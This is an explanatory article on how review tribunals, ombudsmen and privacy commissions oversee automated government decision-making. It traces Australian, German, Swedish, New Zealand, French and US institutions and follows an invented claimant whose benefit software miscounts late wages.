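# How tribunals, ombudsmen and privacy commissions oversee automated government decisions

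## What can a tribunal, an ombudsman and a privacy commission each do?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make an official decision or do a substantial part of the work. Governments have used computers in this way since the 1960s, at first mostly for pensions, taxes and benefits, where one agency handles a very large number of similar cases. A mistake can leave someone without rent money or billed for a debt they do not owe. Besides the ordinary courts, three kinds of body check these decisions. A review tribunal hears appeals against official decisions. An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints about administration and can usually recommend a remedy but not order one. A privacy commission, which many countries call a data protection authority, enforces rules on personal data.

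The ombudsman is the oldest of the three. Sweden created the office in 1809, and it spread slowly until Denmark followed in 1955 and New Zealand, the first common-law country to have one, in 1962. *The Commonwealth Ombudsman still fit for purpose* (Stuhmcke, 2021) counts more than 200 independent ombudsmen in over 100 countries. Tribunals grew with the welfare state, because once laws promised people insurance payments and pensions, governments needed a cheaper and quicker way than the courts to settle disputes about them. Tribunals multiplied with little planning, each with its own procedure. According to *The Kerr Report, 50 Years On* (Administrative Law Matters), Britain passed its Tribunals and Inquiries Act of 1958 after an official inquiry into the problem, the Franks Report. Privacy commissions date from a 1970 law in the German state of Hesse, and were the only one of the three created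 with computers in mind.

### From a fixed formula to a risk score

The simplest software does arithmetic. A benefit law might set a basic rate and subtract fifty cents for every dollar a person earns above a threshold. A programmer writes that into code, and the computer applies it to each file. Software that applies rules written by people is called a rule-based system. Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency, calculates debts with two such programs, ADEX and MultiCal. Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023), in *Automated States*, describe the programs' print-outs as so full of acronyms that ordinary claimants struggle to follow them. A rule-based system can therefore be very hard to understand from outside, but someone who has both the statute and the code can in principle find the line where the code departs from the statute.

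A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than rules someone wrote. Its developers collect past cases with known outcomes, and a statistical procedure adjusts the weight of each personal characteristic until the model's output fits those outcomes as closely as possible. The model then uses these weights, which do not appear in any statute, to score each new person.

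Tools that predict who will stay unemployed for a long time range from old statistical methods to machine learning. Australia's Job Seeker Classification Instrument uses logistic regression, an old method that adds up weighted characteristics and converts the total into a probability. The Flemish employment service in Belgium has a tool that uses machine learning on very large data sets to improve accuracy. Bednarz and Zalnieriute cite a study of the Flemish tool in which jobseekers born outside the country were 2.6 times more likely to be wrongly placed in the high-risk group, although nobody had written a rule to that effect.

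How much a score matters depends on human override, an official's legal and practical power to replace the software's result. In Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia, caseworkers make the final decision when such profiling tools are used, while Australian caseworkers have little room to change the band the tool assigns.

An official who misreads a rule harms the people in one caseload, but with both kinds of software, a fault in a rule, a data source or a program affects every decision that depends on it in the same way. This makes it a systemic error, which bodies that take one complaint at a time see only through individual cases.

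### Merits review and judicial review

Suppose a law lets an agency cancel a debt in "special circumstances", and an official refuses. In judicial review, a court checks whether the refusal was lawful, including whether the official had the power to decide, read the statute correctly and gave the person a fair hearing. If so, the refusal stands, even if the judge would have cancelled the debt. Merits review is an appeal in which the reviewer decides the case afresh and can replace the decision, so a tribunal with that power considers whether it would cancel the debt itself.

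Pearce, in *The Australian Government Administrative Appeals Tribunal*, put the courts' refusal to look beyond legality first among the difficulties that Australia's 1975 tribunal Act sought to overcome. Australian tribunals must reach the "correct or preferable" decision, which means the correct one where the law allows only one answer and the preferable one where it leaves a choice. The Attorney-General's Department's *Overview Administrative Review Tribunal legislation* repeats this standard for the current tribunal.

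An ombudsman does neither kind of review. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Our role* says the office "does not make a fresh decision" but looks at how the agency reached its own. A privacy commission starts with the data and may never consider whether the outcome was right.

Powers vary between countries. The comparison below covers Australia's tribunal, ombudsman and courts, and privacy commissions under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

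| Body | Who can start a case? | What question does it ask? | What evidence can it demand? | Does the result bind the agency? | Can it act before harm occurs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review tribunal (Australia) | A person whose interests the decision affects, or an organisation whose purposes cover the matter | What is the correct or preferable decision? | The agency's reasons and every relevant document | Yes. It can replace the decision or send it back with orders | No. It needs a decision to review, though it can suspend one during the appeal |
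| Ombudsman (Australia) | Anyone with a complaint, or the ombudsman without one | Did the agency act lawfully, fairly and reasonably? | Documents, answers to questions, entry to premises, remote access to electronic records | No. It recommends | Partly. It can inquire without a complaint but cannot halt a system |
| Privacy commission (EU) | The person whose data the agency uses, or the commission itself | Did the agency follow the rules on personal data? | Any information it needs, and access to premises and equipment | Yes, subject to appeal in court | Yes, for some high-risk systems. It can warn an agency or forbid the processing |
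| Courts (Australia) | A person with a grievance about the decision | Was the decision lawful? | Reasons and documents, mostly those the official had at the time | Yes. It usually cancels the decision and returns the case | Seldom. It can suspend a decision that someone has challenged |

### One stopped benefit, four routes

Moira Kemp, an invented claimant, receives a disability benefit that stops in any month when she earns more than $1,000. She earns $700 a month at a garden centre. From January to March her employer mistakenly pays her only $400 a month, and in April it pays her usual $700 plus the missing $900. The benefit agency uses data matching, which compares records held by different agencies to find discrepancies about a person. Its software counts the $1,600 as April earnings and stops her benefit. But the law in her country counts wages in the month when a person earned them,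 so she never earned more than $700 in a month. The program is wrong to stop her benefit, and it makes the same counting error for everyone else who is paid late.

A caseworker who could override the decision could fix this over the phone. Suppose no caseworker can, and that her country has a tribunal and an ombudsman like Australia's and a privacy commission with the powers of a European one.

Moira would probably win at the tribunal. Under the Parliament of Australia's *Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024* (2024), as it stood in September 2024, she has at least 28 days from the decision to apply. Once the tribunal notifies the agency of her application, the agency has 28 days to hand over a statement of reasons and every relevant document it holds, including papers that legal privilege would normally protect. Her benefit does not restart in the meantime unless the tribunal suspends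 the decision. She has to ask for this, and the tribunal will agree only if it thinks a suspension is desirable for the effectiveness of the review. After the review, the tribunal can affirm the decision, vary it, or set it aside. If it sets the decision aside, it can either send the case back to the agency to decide again (remittal) or make a new decision itself. The new decision counts in law as the agency's own and normally takes effect from the date of the old one, so Moira would get her arrears.

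The tribunal cannot order the agency to repair the program, but it can influence the agency indirectly. It must publish any decision that its President thinks has significant implications for administration, and a special panel can issue guidance decisions that most other members must take into account. The President's annual report must also cover any steps taken to identify systemic issues and tell ministers about them. Until the program is repaired, it can stop other people's benefits for the same reason, and they have to appeal too.

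The Ombudsman could investigate the program itself. Moira can complain by phone for free. Under the Parliament of Australia's *Ombudsman Act 1976* (2025), the Ombudsman can compel officials and contractors to produce records and answer questions, and they cannot refuse on the ground that an answer would incriminate them or reveal legal advice. However, the Attorney-General can block material by certifying that its disclosure would, for example, damage defence or expose Cabinet deliberations. The Ombudsman investigates in private and must give the head of the agency a chance to respond before making a critical report.

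Since February 2025, investigators have also been able to connect remotely to an agency's electronic records after giving written notice. This power comes from Australia's *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025*, which followed the inquiry into Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering benefit debts. Agency heads and staff must now use their "best endeavours" to help the Ombudsman. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS*, this may mean lending an investigator an agency device or handing over relevant material that the investigator did not know to ask for.

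With that access, an investigator could find the faulty line of code and count the people it affected. Based on the list in the Fitzroy Legal Service's *The Law Handbook 2024* (2024), the Ombudsman could then recommend that the agency correct the program, reconsider the old cases, apologise and, in limited circumstances, pay compensation. The agency may decline, which would leave Moira without a benefit even though the report supports her.

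The Ombudsman can do all of this without a complaint from Moira, by opening an own-motion investigation. In such an investigation, the Ombudsman sets the scope and the standards, collects documents and sometimes a sample of live cases, and shows the agency a draft report. Under the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman own motion investigations* (2021), the Ombudsman decides whether publishing the report is in the public interest. The power to investigate without a complaint matters because many people in Moira's position never complain. Stuhmcke argues that complaints to government ombudsmen come mostly from older, middle-class people and rarely from the socially disadvantaged, the people a benefits program is most likely to hurt.

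The privacy commission is the least certain of her routes. The wage record is accurate, because her employer did pay $1,600 in April. The error lies in the legal meaning the program gave to the payment date, and a commission could reasonably treat that as a question for the tribunal. Her case would be much stronger if the software had matched her to another Moira Kemp's wages, because the GDPR requires accurate data and the commission could order a correction. It could also order the agency to stop the matching if the matching had no proper legal basis. The GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. However, Ng (2021) points out in *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State* that a national law can authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards, and benefit agencies usually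 act under a law of their own. The commission cannot award her the benefit, whatever it finds.

A privacy commission can sometimes examine a system before it starts operating, which is called a prior check. The GDPR keeps a narrow form of this check, requiring an agency to consult the commission first when the agency's own assessment shows a high risk that it cannot reduce. A commission that examined the matching program in this way might have asked about late wages before April.

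Moira has a good argument in court because the agency misread the statute. The judge would probably cancel the decision and return it to the agency, and the court's reading of the statute would govern every similar case. That would help other claimants more than anything the tribunal can do. But going to court is expensive and slow, and whether it works depends on the type of mistake. If the software had merely used a wrong figure for her hours, a court would often leave the finding alone, and the tribunal would be the place to correct it.

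If a learned model replaced the faulty rule and scored Moira as a likely fraud, and an official then stopped her payments, the tribunal could still help. It could look at her payslips and decide her entitlement without examining the model. But if the score only led to her being inspected repeatedly, she might have nothing to appeal against, because the tribunal can review a decision only where legislation provides for it. The ombudsman and the privacy commission could both look at how she was selected, but they would have to judge a set of weights, with no line of code that contradicts the statute.

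### Australia's system after the Kerr report

Few countries planned these bodies together, though Australia came close. Before the 1970s, a person with a grievance against the federal government could write to a member of parliament or seek one of the old court orders, such as certiorari, which cancels an unlawful decision. Boughey (2021) calls these mechanisms ad hoc in *50 years after the Kerr Report*. In 1968 the government set up a committee of lawyers under Sir John Kerr, a judge, to recommend something better.

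The prime minister, William McMahon, presented the committee's report to Parliament on 14 October 1971. His summary, *Report of the Commonwealth Administrative Review Committee* (McMahon, 1971), describes a new administrative court that would review federal decisions on legal grounds only, and a tribunal beside it that would review the exercise of discretion on the merits. A council would supervise tribunal procedure and recommend which discretions should be open to appeal. A "general counsel for grievances" would sit on the council and have the right to appear before both the court and the tribunal. Stuhmcke explains that this official would have advised complainants of their rights and brought cases for them. Moira Kemp could have taken her complaint to one office and had a lawyer there bring it before the tribunal.

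McMahon warned that formal review would add to the time and cost of administration, and announced that a small group would study which discretionary powers needed it. This group became the Bland Committee, which reported in 1973 and proposed a more modest ombudsman, outside the appeals system and focused on individual complaints. Parliament adopted this model, which a 1991 review of the office described as "generally better at swatting flies than hunting lions". The model has a drawback for automated decisions, because a systemic error looks minor in each separate complaint.

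The rest of the package followed quickly. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal opened on 1 July 1976 and the Administrative Review Council first met that December, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Reviewing the reviewer*. The Federal Court, which replaced the proposed administrative court, began work in February 1977, and the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act became law in June. The Ombudsman started the same year. Ng, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era*, also count the Freedom of Information Act 1982 and the Privacy Act 1988 as part of this "new administrative law".

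The designers assumed that people would make the decisions. Ng reports that by 2003 the Administrative Review Council could list the tax office and the defence and veterans' departments among the agencies using automated systems. The assumption became a problem in 2018, when a majority of the Federal Court held in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* that a "decision" under the 1977 Act must involve a mental process of deliberation. On Ng's reading, an official who relies on software still makes a decision, but a result that a computer produces alone probably does not count as one, so an agency could escape this form of judicial review by removing the last human. The dissenting judge objected that departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions. Ng thought a constitutional challenge might still be possible, but as of 2021 no case had settled the point.

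The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the older tribunal on 14 October 2024. The Act that created it also revived the Administrative Review Council, which an earlier government had abolished. The tribunal's President, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Australian Information Commissioner, whose office handles privacy complaints, are all members of the council. The council can inquire into systemic issues in government decisions on its own initiative but, like the Ombudsman, can only make recommendations. Ministers must table its reports in Parliament.

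## Why were offices created to watch government computers?

The lawyers who designed Australia's tribunals and ombudsman around 1970 had human officials in mind. Politicians in West Germany and Sweden were already arguing about government computers. They worried more about computers combining records that agencies had always kept separate than about computers making wrong decisions.

Paper had kept government records apart without anyone planning it. Frohman, in *The Politics of Personal Information*, a history of surveillance and privacy in West Germany, explains that paper files limited how much a large organisation could collect, so most information stayed in local offices. People thought of privacy as a matter of home and family. If they worried about official records at all, they worried that an outsider might get hold of them.

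The West German state of Hesse was among the first governments to try to join its records. The 2019 chapter *National Data Protection Laws before 1980* traces the effort to a 1965 long-term development plan. Planners hoped that with enough data they could "replace the most intuitive political decisions by rational conclusions". In December 1969 the state parliament passed a law setting up a central computing agency and regional computer centres for state and local government.

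*Erster Tätigkeitsbericht* (1972) explains what people feared. It was the first activity report of Hesse's data protection commissioner (*Hessischer Datenschutzbeauftragter*), the first official whose job was to watch government computers. More than 100 separate card indexes held each citizen's name, address, date of birth and marital status. An integrated system would store these details once, and any authorised agency could call them up. This would save a great deal of work, but it would also remove the separation between departments that had stopped the state from knowing everything about a person. Citizens who told a local office about an illness or a debt had a fair idea of who would read it, but once the details were in a shared system, they could not tell where the details went or what they were used for.

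Parliament also worried that ministers would be able to analyse the whole state's data before making a proposal, while the members who were supposed to check them would have only what ministers chose to hand over. The commissioner thought this was connected to the state's growing knowledge of its citizens, because an administration that knows more about each citizen also becomes more powerful in relation to parliament.

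He also worried about recorded opinions, such as an assessment of someone's performance or a police suspicion. An official who receives one from another agency does not know how it was formed and will usually misjudge it, and a single unfavourable entry can damage a person's prospects. He wanted these records to stay inside the agency that produced them, but did not propose banning them, because schools, doctors and the police could not work without them. A risk score that one agency passes to another today raises the same problem.

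### Hesse's commissioner

Hesse passed its Data Protection Act on 7 October 1970. On 8 June 1971 the state parliament elected Willi Birkelbach, the state government's nominee, as the first data protection commissioner. He held the office until 1975, according to *Hessian Data Protection Officer (HDSB)* in Wiesbaden's city encyclopedia.

Birkelbach began by finding out what the state administration's computers did. At the end of 1971 they handled 157 tasks fully and 87 partly, in areas such as residents' registration, finance, health, welfare, education and policing, and the state planned to add about 250 more. These rule-based systems still did only routine bulk work, such as calculating salaries, pensions and tax debts, but the administration already depended on them. Birkelbach noted that staff could hardly calculate index-linked pensions without a computer any more.

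One of Birkelbach's two jobs under the Act was to protect citizens. Anyone who believed that government data processing had violated their rights could complain to him, and every state and local authority had to give him the information he needed. People could also demand that wrong data be corrected, but the Act gave them no right to see their own records, which made it hard to know whether anything needed correcting. Birkelbach urged the government to tell agencies to answer requests to see records anyway.

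His other job was to protect the balance of power by watching whether computers shifted power between parliament and government, or between the state and its municipalities. The Act also entitled the state parliament, its party groups and local councils to answers drawn from the stored data, as long as the answers identified nobody and a program existed to produce them. If an authority refused or gave a poor answer, these bodies could ask the commissioner to find out why. Later privacy commissions mostly look after individuals.

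Birkelbach could report violations and propose improvements, but could not order an agency to do anything. Legal scholars had already objected that he would achieve little without that power. Birkelbach thought advice was enough because his office was meant to warn of dangers before they caused harm. He also argued that an official who could give orders to the administration would, under the constitution, be part of the executive. A minister would then have to supervise that official and answer for him in parliament, which would make him part of the administration he was checking. Birkelbach replied to the scholars that the ministries had so far taken his suggestions as the legislature intended. But he had been in office for less than ten months, and following his advice had not yet been expensive for any agency.

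Birkelbach's argument for acting early is stronger. Many people wanted to see how computing developed before passing laws about it. He answered that once a government had paid for the machines and reorganised its offices around them, the cost of changing course would leave lawmakers little choice but to fit the law to the computers. Later additions might be very expensive or impossible.

### Sweden's census and its Data Inspection Board

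Sweden had a different starting point, because its laws had long made official documents public. According to Ilshammar (2007), in *When Computers Became Dangerous*, Kurt Hugosson, a Social Democrat who had run Gothenburg's statistics office, asked the first parliamentary question on computers and privacy in 1967. A company had used the public-access rule to microfilm a housing authority's records, then put them on a computer and offered them for sale, although applicants had given those details only to get a home. In 1969 the government set up a committee to examine how public access and privacy could coexist.

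The census of October 1970 turned this into a national row, even though its questions differed little from those of 1960 and 1965. Critics objected that agencies could use citizens' personal code numbers to link files, and that Statistics Sweden, which ran the census, sold personal data. Left-wing critics disliked the commercial use, while liberals and conservatives feared a state that knew too much. The Parliamentary Ombudsman had to rule on 23 complaints.

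Ordinary Swedes may have been calmer than the newspapers. In a survey that autumn, 71 per cent of respondents thought the census had been useful and only 13 per cent had felt uneasy about giving some of the details, though 35 per cent saw a risk of leaks. Statistics Sweden ran the survey itself, which is a reason for some caution. In parliament, however, there was enough concern that in spring 1972 the three non-socialist parties and the communists, who seldom cooperated, blocked funding for a central population register.

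Sweden's parliament adopted the Data Act, the first national law of its kind, on 12 April 1973. The Act came into force that July. It created a Data Inspection Board and made it an offence to set up a computer file of personal data without the Board's permission. The Board could also attach conditions to its permission and inspect premises.

The Act gave Sweden's Data Inspection Board limited power over government decisions. The Board's English text of the law, *The Data Act 1973* (1973), which includes amendments up to 1989, requires it to allow a file unless it has reason to expect "undue encroachment upon the privacy" of the people in it. An agency could meet that test even if its formula miscalculated everyone's benefit payments. The government and parliament could also create files by their own decision. They had to ask for the Board's opinion on the more sensitive ones, but the Board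 could not prohibit them. Appeals against the Board went to the government.

Ilshammar calls the Act a compromise that restricted access to personal data "at least on paper" but generally let agencies keep using and expanding their files. The sharpest disagreements on the committee were between representatives of different public bodies, and private companies took little interest. On this account, the Board did as much to make computerisation acceptable to the public as to restrain it.

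### New South Wales and New Zealand borrow the ombudsman

The Australian state of New South Wales passed its *Privacy Committee Act* in April 1975, about two years before the Commonwealth Ombudsman began work. The bill provided for a committee of 12 to 15 members, including the state Ombudsman, a member of parliament from each side and at least two university staff. The Governor appointed most members, many of them nominated by the minister. The NSW Privacy Committee described itself as possibly the only permanent body in the world responsible for the whole range of privacy issues in both the public and private sectors. According to Research Data Australia, a new privacy law abolished the committee in February 1999.

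On 9 September 1976, New Zealand passed an Act to govern a single computer system in the town of Wanganui, and the Act created a Privacy Commissioner. The system let the police, the transport ministry and the justice system share information for the first time, according to NZHistory's *Wanganui Computer legislation enacted*. It held every vehicle registration, driver's licence, firearms licence and criminal conviction. The Governor-General appointed George Laking, who was already an Ombudsman, as commissioner on the recommendation of the House of Representatives, according to The New Zealand Gazette's *Government Appointments and Land Declarations* (1977).

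Laking stressed how narrow his role was, pointing out in The Press' *Computor-data queries* (June 1977) that a separate policy committee was mainly responsible for running the centre lawfully. The Press' *Computer 'watchdog' appointed* (1977) lists the committee's members: a retired judge as chair, four other outsiders, the head of the State Services Commission, and the heads of the police, justice and transport departments, whose staff used the computer. Laking's job was to send people copies of their records and investigate complaints. He could also open inquiries himself, and his first concerned an employee who had looked at information without authority.

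His figures give an early idea of what people find when they can check a government file. The Press' *Many overestimate computer's scope* (1978) reports that he received 1,481 formal requests in the year to March 1978. About a fifth of applicants had no record at all, and about two thirds had only a driver's licence or vehicle registration. Many had written believing that the computer also held their tax debts or medical history. Of the 31 people who complained that an entry was wrong, 12 were right and six were partly right, while four cases were still open. Two thirds of the finished complaints were therefore at least partly correct, although many concerned minor errors in transport records. In more serious cases, two people said they had never heard of the orders banning them from having firearms. These checks depended on people asking, and in the year to March 1979, after Laking had left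 the post, the commissioner sent out only 839 replies, according to The Press' *The "Act"* (1980). Nobody could ask to see the police files on wanted persons or on criminals' methods.

### SAFARI and the French law of 1978

In March 1974 *Le Monde* published an article whose headline translates as "Safari, or the hunt for the French". SAFARI was a government plan to give each citizen a single number and use it to link all the administration's files. *Enjeux éthiques du numérique dans le secteur social* (Bertaud du Chazaud and Delisle, 2019) reports that the public outcry pushed the government to abandon the plan.

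The planned identifier was the social security number, according to the CNIL's *Rapport de la Commission nationale de l'Informatique et des Libertés* (1980). After the article, the government temporarily stopped agencies from connecting more files without the prime minister's permission and appointed a commission of 12 people, chaired by the vice-president of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. In 1975 this commission proposed a largely independent body that would act as a kind of social conscience on computing, informing the public and helping other parts of the state to use their own powers. Parliament broadened the government's bill, which became the law of 6 January 1978 and created the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés, or CNIL. Agencies had to ask for the CNIL's opinion before they created a system that processed personal data, while private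 companies only had to declare theirs.

Unlike earlier laws, the French law covered decisions as well as files. Its second article barred courts from basing any ruling that assessed human behaviour on automated processing that defined a person's profile or personality. Administrative agencies and private companies could use such processing, but not as the sole basis for a decision that assessed human behaviour.

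The ban on administrative decisions therefore applied only if the decision assessed behaviour, the computer produced a profile, and that profile was the sole basis for the decision. Most government computing of the 1970s fell outside it. A program that works out a pension from a salary record does not assess behaviour. Neither does the program that stopped the benefit of Moira Kemp, the invented claimant whose late wages the agency counted in the wrong month. A learned model that scores people as likely frauds fits the description much better, even though the rule was written in the 1970s. But the word "sole" leaves a wide gap, because an agency can have an official confirm each score. The GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions has the same weakness.

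Article 3 had no such gap. It gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when someone relied on the results against them. The right applied whether or not an official was also involved, and whether or not the program had built a profile. Moira could have used it to ask how the software counted her wages and to argue that the method was wrong. The "reasoning" in a fixed formula is a rule that someone can write down, but it is much less clear what an agency would have to hand over for a learned model.

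### The American decision to do without a commission

The United States started arguing about computers and privacy before most of Europe, and Ilshammar counts the American lawyer Alan Westin's book *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) among the influences on the Swedish debate. But unlike Sweden, the United States did not create a permanent outside body to take complaints or inspect computers. In 1974 the US Senate considered a proposal for a federal privacy board, but Congress dropped it from the final Privacy Act. The Act gave people the right to see and correct federal records about themselves and to sue agencies that broke the rules. Congress also created a temporary commission to study the subject, and left the job of issuing guidelines to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which works for the president.

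Agencies increasingly used data matching to find people who owed the government money or were claiming benefits they were not entitled to. Congress responded with the *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988*. Agencies that wanted to match records had to sign a written agreement on what they would do, and had to notify Congress, OMB and the public. Before an agency cut or stopped someone's benefit because of a match, it had to verify the information independently, notify the person and give them a chance to contest it.

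These rules apply when a decision is made, a stage the Hesse and Swedish laws did not cover. Notice would have been more useful to Moira than verification. She could have explained the late wages before her benefit stopped. Verification might have achieved nothing, because the wage record was accurate.

Supervision was the weak point. Each agency involved in matching had to set up a Data Integrity Board of its own senior officials to approve and review its matching agreements. The boards were also supposed to see an analysis of whether a match would save more than it cost, but the Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection* notes that this requirement can be waived.

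Five years later, Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) reviewed the results. GAO's *Computer Matching* (1993) identified 71 matching programs at 14 agencies, involving 447 agreements, and examined 277 of them in depth. According to its title, the Act had "little affected" the quality of decisions and the analyses behind them. A summary headlined *US Government Report Says Data Matching Controls Largely Ignored* lists inadequate cost-benefit analyses and inadequate supervision by the boards among the problems. The in-depth review tested whether agreements contained what the Act required, so it is good evidence that the boards approved poor paperwork, but it does not measure how many people wrongly lost a benefit.

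The audit office, GAO, returned to the subject in *Computer Matching Act* (2014), which covered seven agencies. Twenty-five years after the Act, it was still recommending that OMB and the agencies make their practice consistent. According to GAO, the Education Department was the only agency that did not agree, and OMB did not say whether it agreed. No one outside the executive could order either of them to follow a recommendation.

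### Who appoints, who pays and what is covered

The designs differ most in how far the body stands from the officials it checks.

| Body | Who chooses its members? | Whose budget or department is it attached to? | What does it cover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse commissioner (1970) | State parliament, on the government's proposal | The state premier's office | State and local government only, until 2011 |
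| Swedish Data Inspection Board (1973) | The government names the director general, who chairs a board that includes members of parliament | Justice ministry, with licence fees as well | Government and private files |
| New South Wales Privacy Committee (1975) | The Governor, with many members nominated by the minister | Attorney General's Department, by 1987 | Government and private sector |
| Wanganui Privacy Commissioner, New Zealand (1976) | The Governor-General, on the House's recommendation | None. The commissioner answers to Parliament | One shared law-enforcement computer |
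| CNIL, France (1978) | Parliament, the high courts and the Economic and Social Council elect 12 of its 17 members | A separate line in the justice ministry's budget | Government and private files |
| Data Integrity Boards, United States (1988) | The head of the agency | The agency itself | That agency's matching programs |

Parliaments helped choose the people in charge in Hesse, France and New Zealand, but independence depends on more than who makes the appointment. In Hesse, France and Sweden, the office got its money through a part of the executive that it was supposed to watch. France tried to reduce the risk to independence by exempting the CNIL from the usual advance control of its spending, leaving the Court of Auditors to check the accounts afterwards. Sweden instead protected the Board's director general. The government made the appointment without a time limit and only a court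 could end it, according to the CNIL, whose staff visited Stockholm in 1979.

The German state of Hesse left private companies out of its Act because federal law governed private dealings and because a company could avoid a state rule by moving its computer out of the state. But the Act did cover private companies that processed data for a public authority. Birkelbach explained that coverage depended on whether the computer carried out a public task, not on where it was.

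## Did requiring permission before a system started work?

Hesse's commissioner could warn an agency about a planned system, but the agency could build it anyway. Sweden and France required agencies to ask their regulators first. An agency that needs an answer before it can start a system has a reason to listen while the system is still easy to change. In practice, most of the paperwork concerned harmless files, and some of the systems that worried people most were already running when agencies sent in their requests.

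### Sweden's permit for each register

Under Sweden's 1973 Data Act, the Data Inspection Board had to judge whether a computer file would intrude too far on privacy before allowing it. The Board considered the kind and amount of data, where the data came from, and what the people in the file thought, or would probably think, of it. If it granted a permit, it set the file's purpose and could add conditions on matters such as the file's contents, who received the data and when the keeper had to delete them. Changing or extending the file required a new permit. According to the Board's English text of the Act, a keeper who went ahead without one risked a fine or up to a year in prison.

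Public authorities faced looser rules than companies. Applicants needed special reasons to record illnesses, criminal convictions or welfare payments, unless they were authorities that the law made responsible for keeping such records. Registers ordered by the government or parliament needed no permit. By 1989 the Board could set conditions for the more sensitive of these, but only on points that the government and parliament had left open. An agency acting without such an order still had to apply for a permit, but a minister who expected difficulty could ask the cabinet to order the register instead.

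The Board had too many applications from the start. Regeringen's *Datainspektionen kompetens effektivitet service* (2002), the report of an inquiry for the Swedish government, describes how the Board set up a simplified procedure for types of file on which it had a settled view. The keeper filled in a special form, and the Board issued a permit with standard conditions without really examining the application. Even so, the Board received far more cases than the Act's drafters had expected. It put most of its staff on permits and had little time left to inspect files already in use.

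The permit rule also covered activities that had little to do with government power. The operator of an electronic bulletin board complains in *The Swedish Data Act is in conflict with freedom of speech* that the Board first ordered him to close the service, then allowed it on condition that nobody discussed politics or religion there. He also says the Board refused an author permission to write a book on a computer, until the government reversed the decision on appeal. His account is one-sided because he was a party to one of these disputes, but it shows how broadly the Board could read "personal file".

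### France's opinion on each public system

Under the French law of 1978, companies only had to declare their files, but a public body had to send the CNIL a draft of the regulation that would create its system. Commissioners studied the file, held hearings and sometimes watched a test, then voted on an opinion approving the system, approving it with conditions or opposing it. The system could not start without a favourable opinion. According to the CNIL's *9e rapport annuel 1988*, this also applied to private companies running a public service.

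The government could override an unfavourable opinion only by issuing a decree with the agreement of the Conseil d'État, the court that also advises ministers on draft decrees. The CNIL had two months to reply, which its president could extend once, and after that its silence counted as approval. Agencies relied on this rule. The CNAMTS's *Décision du 15 mai 1997* (1997) added a new purpose to one of the national health insurance fund's statistical systems, citing a CNIL opinion "deemed favourable" since 3 May.

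Agencies only had to declare systems that were already running in 1978, though the CNIL could choose to examine one and give an opinion on it. An agency could also ask for an opinion, as the health ministry did in the two cases below. Both systems were already in use when it asked, so neither case shows what happens when a regulator reviews a system before it is built.

The CNIL's second year was the first in which the procedure was properly in use. According to the CNIL's *2eme rapport d'activité* (1982), it received 16,812 declarations between October 1980 and September 1981, 13,718 of them from the private sector. It adopted 90 opinions (an inventory in the same report counts 98), compared with 11 in the previous period. No public body had yet overridden a CNIL opinion. The commission attributed this to its discussions with agencies while it examined their requests. Another explanation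 is that it usually approved systems with amendments, so agencies got most of what they wanted and had little reason to override it.

### AUDASS, an approval with deletions

AUDASS was the health ministry's computer system for managing child welfare. One file covered the children who received help and another covered the foster carers and homes that looked after them. Families in Val-d'Oise, near Paris, complained about the system, and unions criticised it. When the ministry asked the CNIL for an opinion in June 1980, it had already removed, on its own initiative, the codes for the family's religion and the reason the child was receiving help.

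In its opinion of 18 November 1980 the CNIL accepted the purpose of the system, which was to administer the aid and produce statistics for planning. It then reviewed the files field by field and ordered the removal of the family's country of origin and of information connected with the justice system, which covered children who had run away or been in prison. It also ordered the removal of details about the family, including the employer and social security number of the head of the household, because nobody needed them to manage the child's case. The ministry had to delete each child's data fifteen months after the child left the service. Only computer centres under the health ministry's authority, with staff bound by professional secrecy, could run the files. The ministry's order creating the amended system appeared in the official journal in March 1981.

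These changes protect a child who might otherwise have carried a record of running away into adult life, but they all concern what the state stored, for how long and who could see it. The CNIL did not test whether children received the right help. A similar examination of the program that stopped Moira Kemp's benefit would have covered the wage data and the agencies that received them, but could easily have missed that the program counted late wages in the wrong month.

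### GAMIN, a refusal

In 1970 the French parliament, wanting to detect disabilities early, required doctors to fill in a health certificate for every child at eight days, nine months and two years, and made family allowances depend on it. The health ministry designed software called GAMIN to process the certificates, and from 1973 introduced it in 34 départements (similar to counties), where 60 per cent of the country's young children lived.

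For *Le système GAMIN*, Hoffsaes (1982) interviewed the designers, their opponents and the unions, and described how the system worked. Each certificate contained medical findings, the family's recorded nationality and the occupations of the mother and the person who drew the allowance. The program compared the certificate with a list of criteria and, if the child met them, printed a "priority child" form that gave the reasons, which could be medical, the parents' occupation or both. The local maternal and child health service then decided whether to do nothing, contact the family's doctor or send a social worker to the home.

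According to the CNIL, the model used about 170 medical and social risk factors. Some came straight from the certificate, and the program generated others by combining them. People wrote the criteria, so GAMIN was a rule-based system, but like many learned models today, it chose which people officials should look at.

Many of the people who had to use GAMIN resisted it. At the end of 1974, social workers in Paris and Val-de-Marne decided not to answer the forms. By Hoffsaes's count, opposition arose in about a third of the départements that used the system, and at least three elected councils refused to fund it. Doctors often left out information that could harm a child if it leaked. Simone Veil, the health minister for much of the 1970s, disliked GAMIN and asked the social affairs inspectorate to study it. Its 1977 report was very critical, but the inspectors concluded that half-measures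 had made GAMIN ineffective and recommended going further with it.

The ministry asked the CNIL for an opinion in August 1980. The CNIL heard unions and the professional bodies of doctors and midwives, and on 16 June 1981 it gave an unfavourable opinion on the system's main purpose.

The CNIL agreed that the priority form could count as a profile, but held that the 1978 law's ban on decisions based solely on a profile did not apply, because the form was only one element in a doctor's decision. It relied instead on Article 1, which says computing must serve citizens and not harm human identity, rights or privacy, and Article 3, which gives people the right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated processing.

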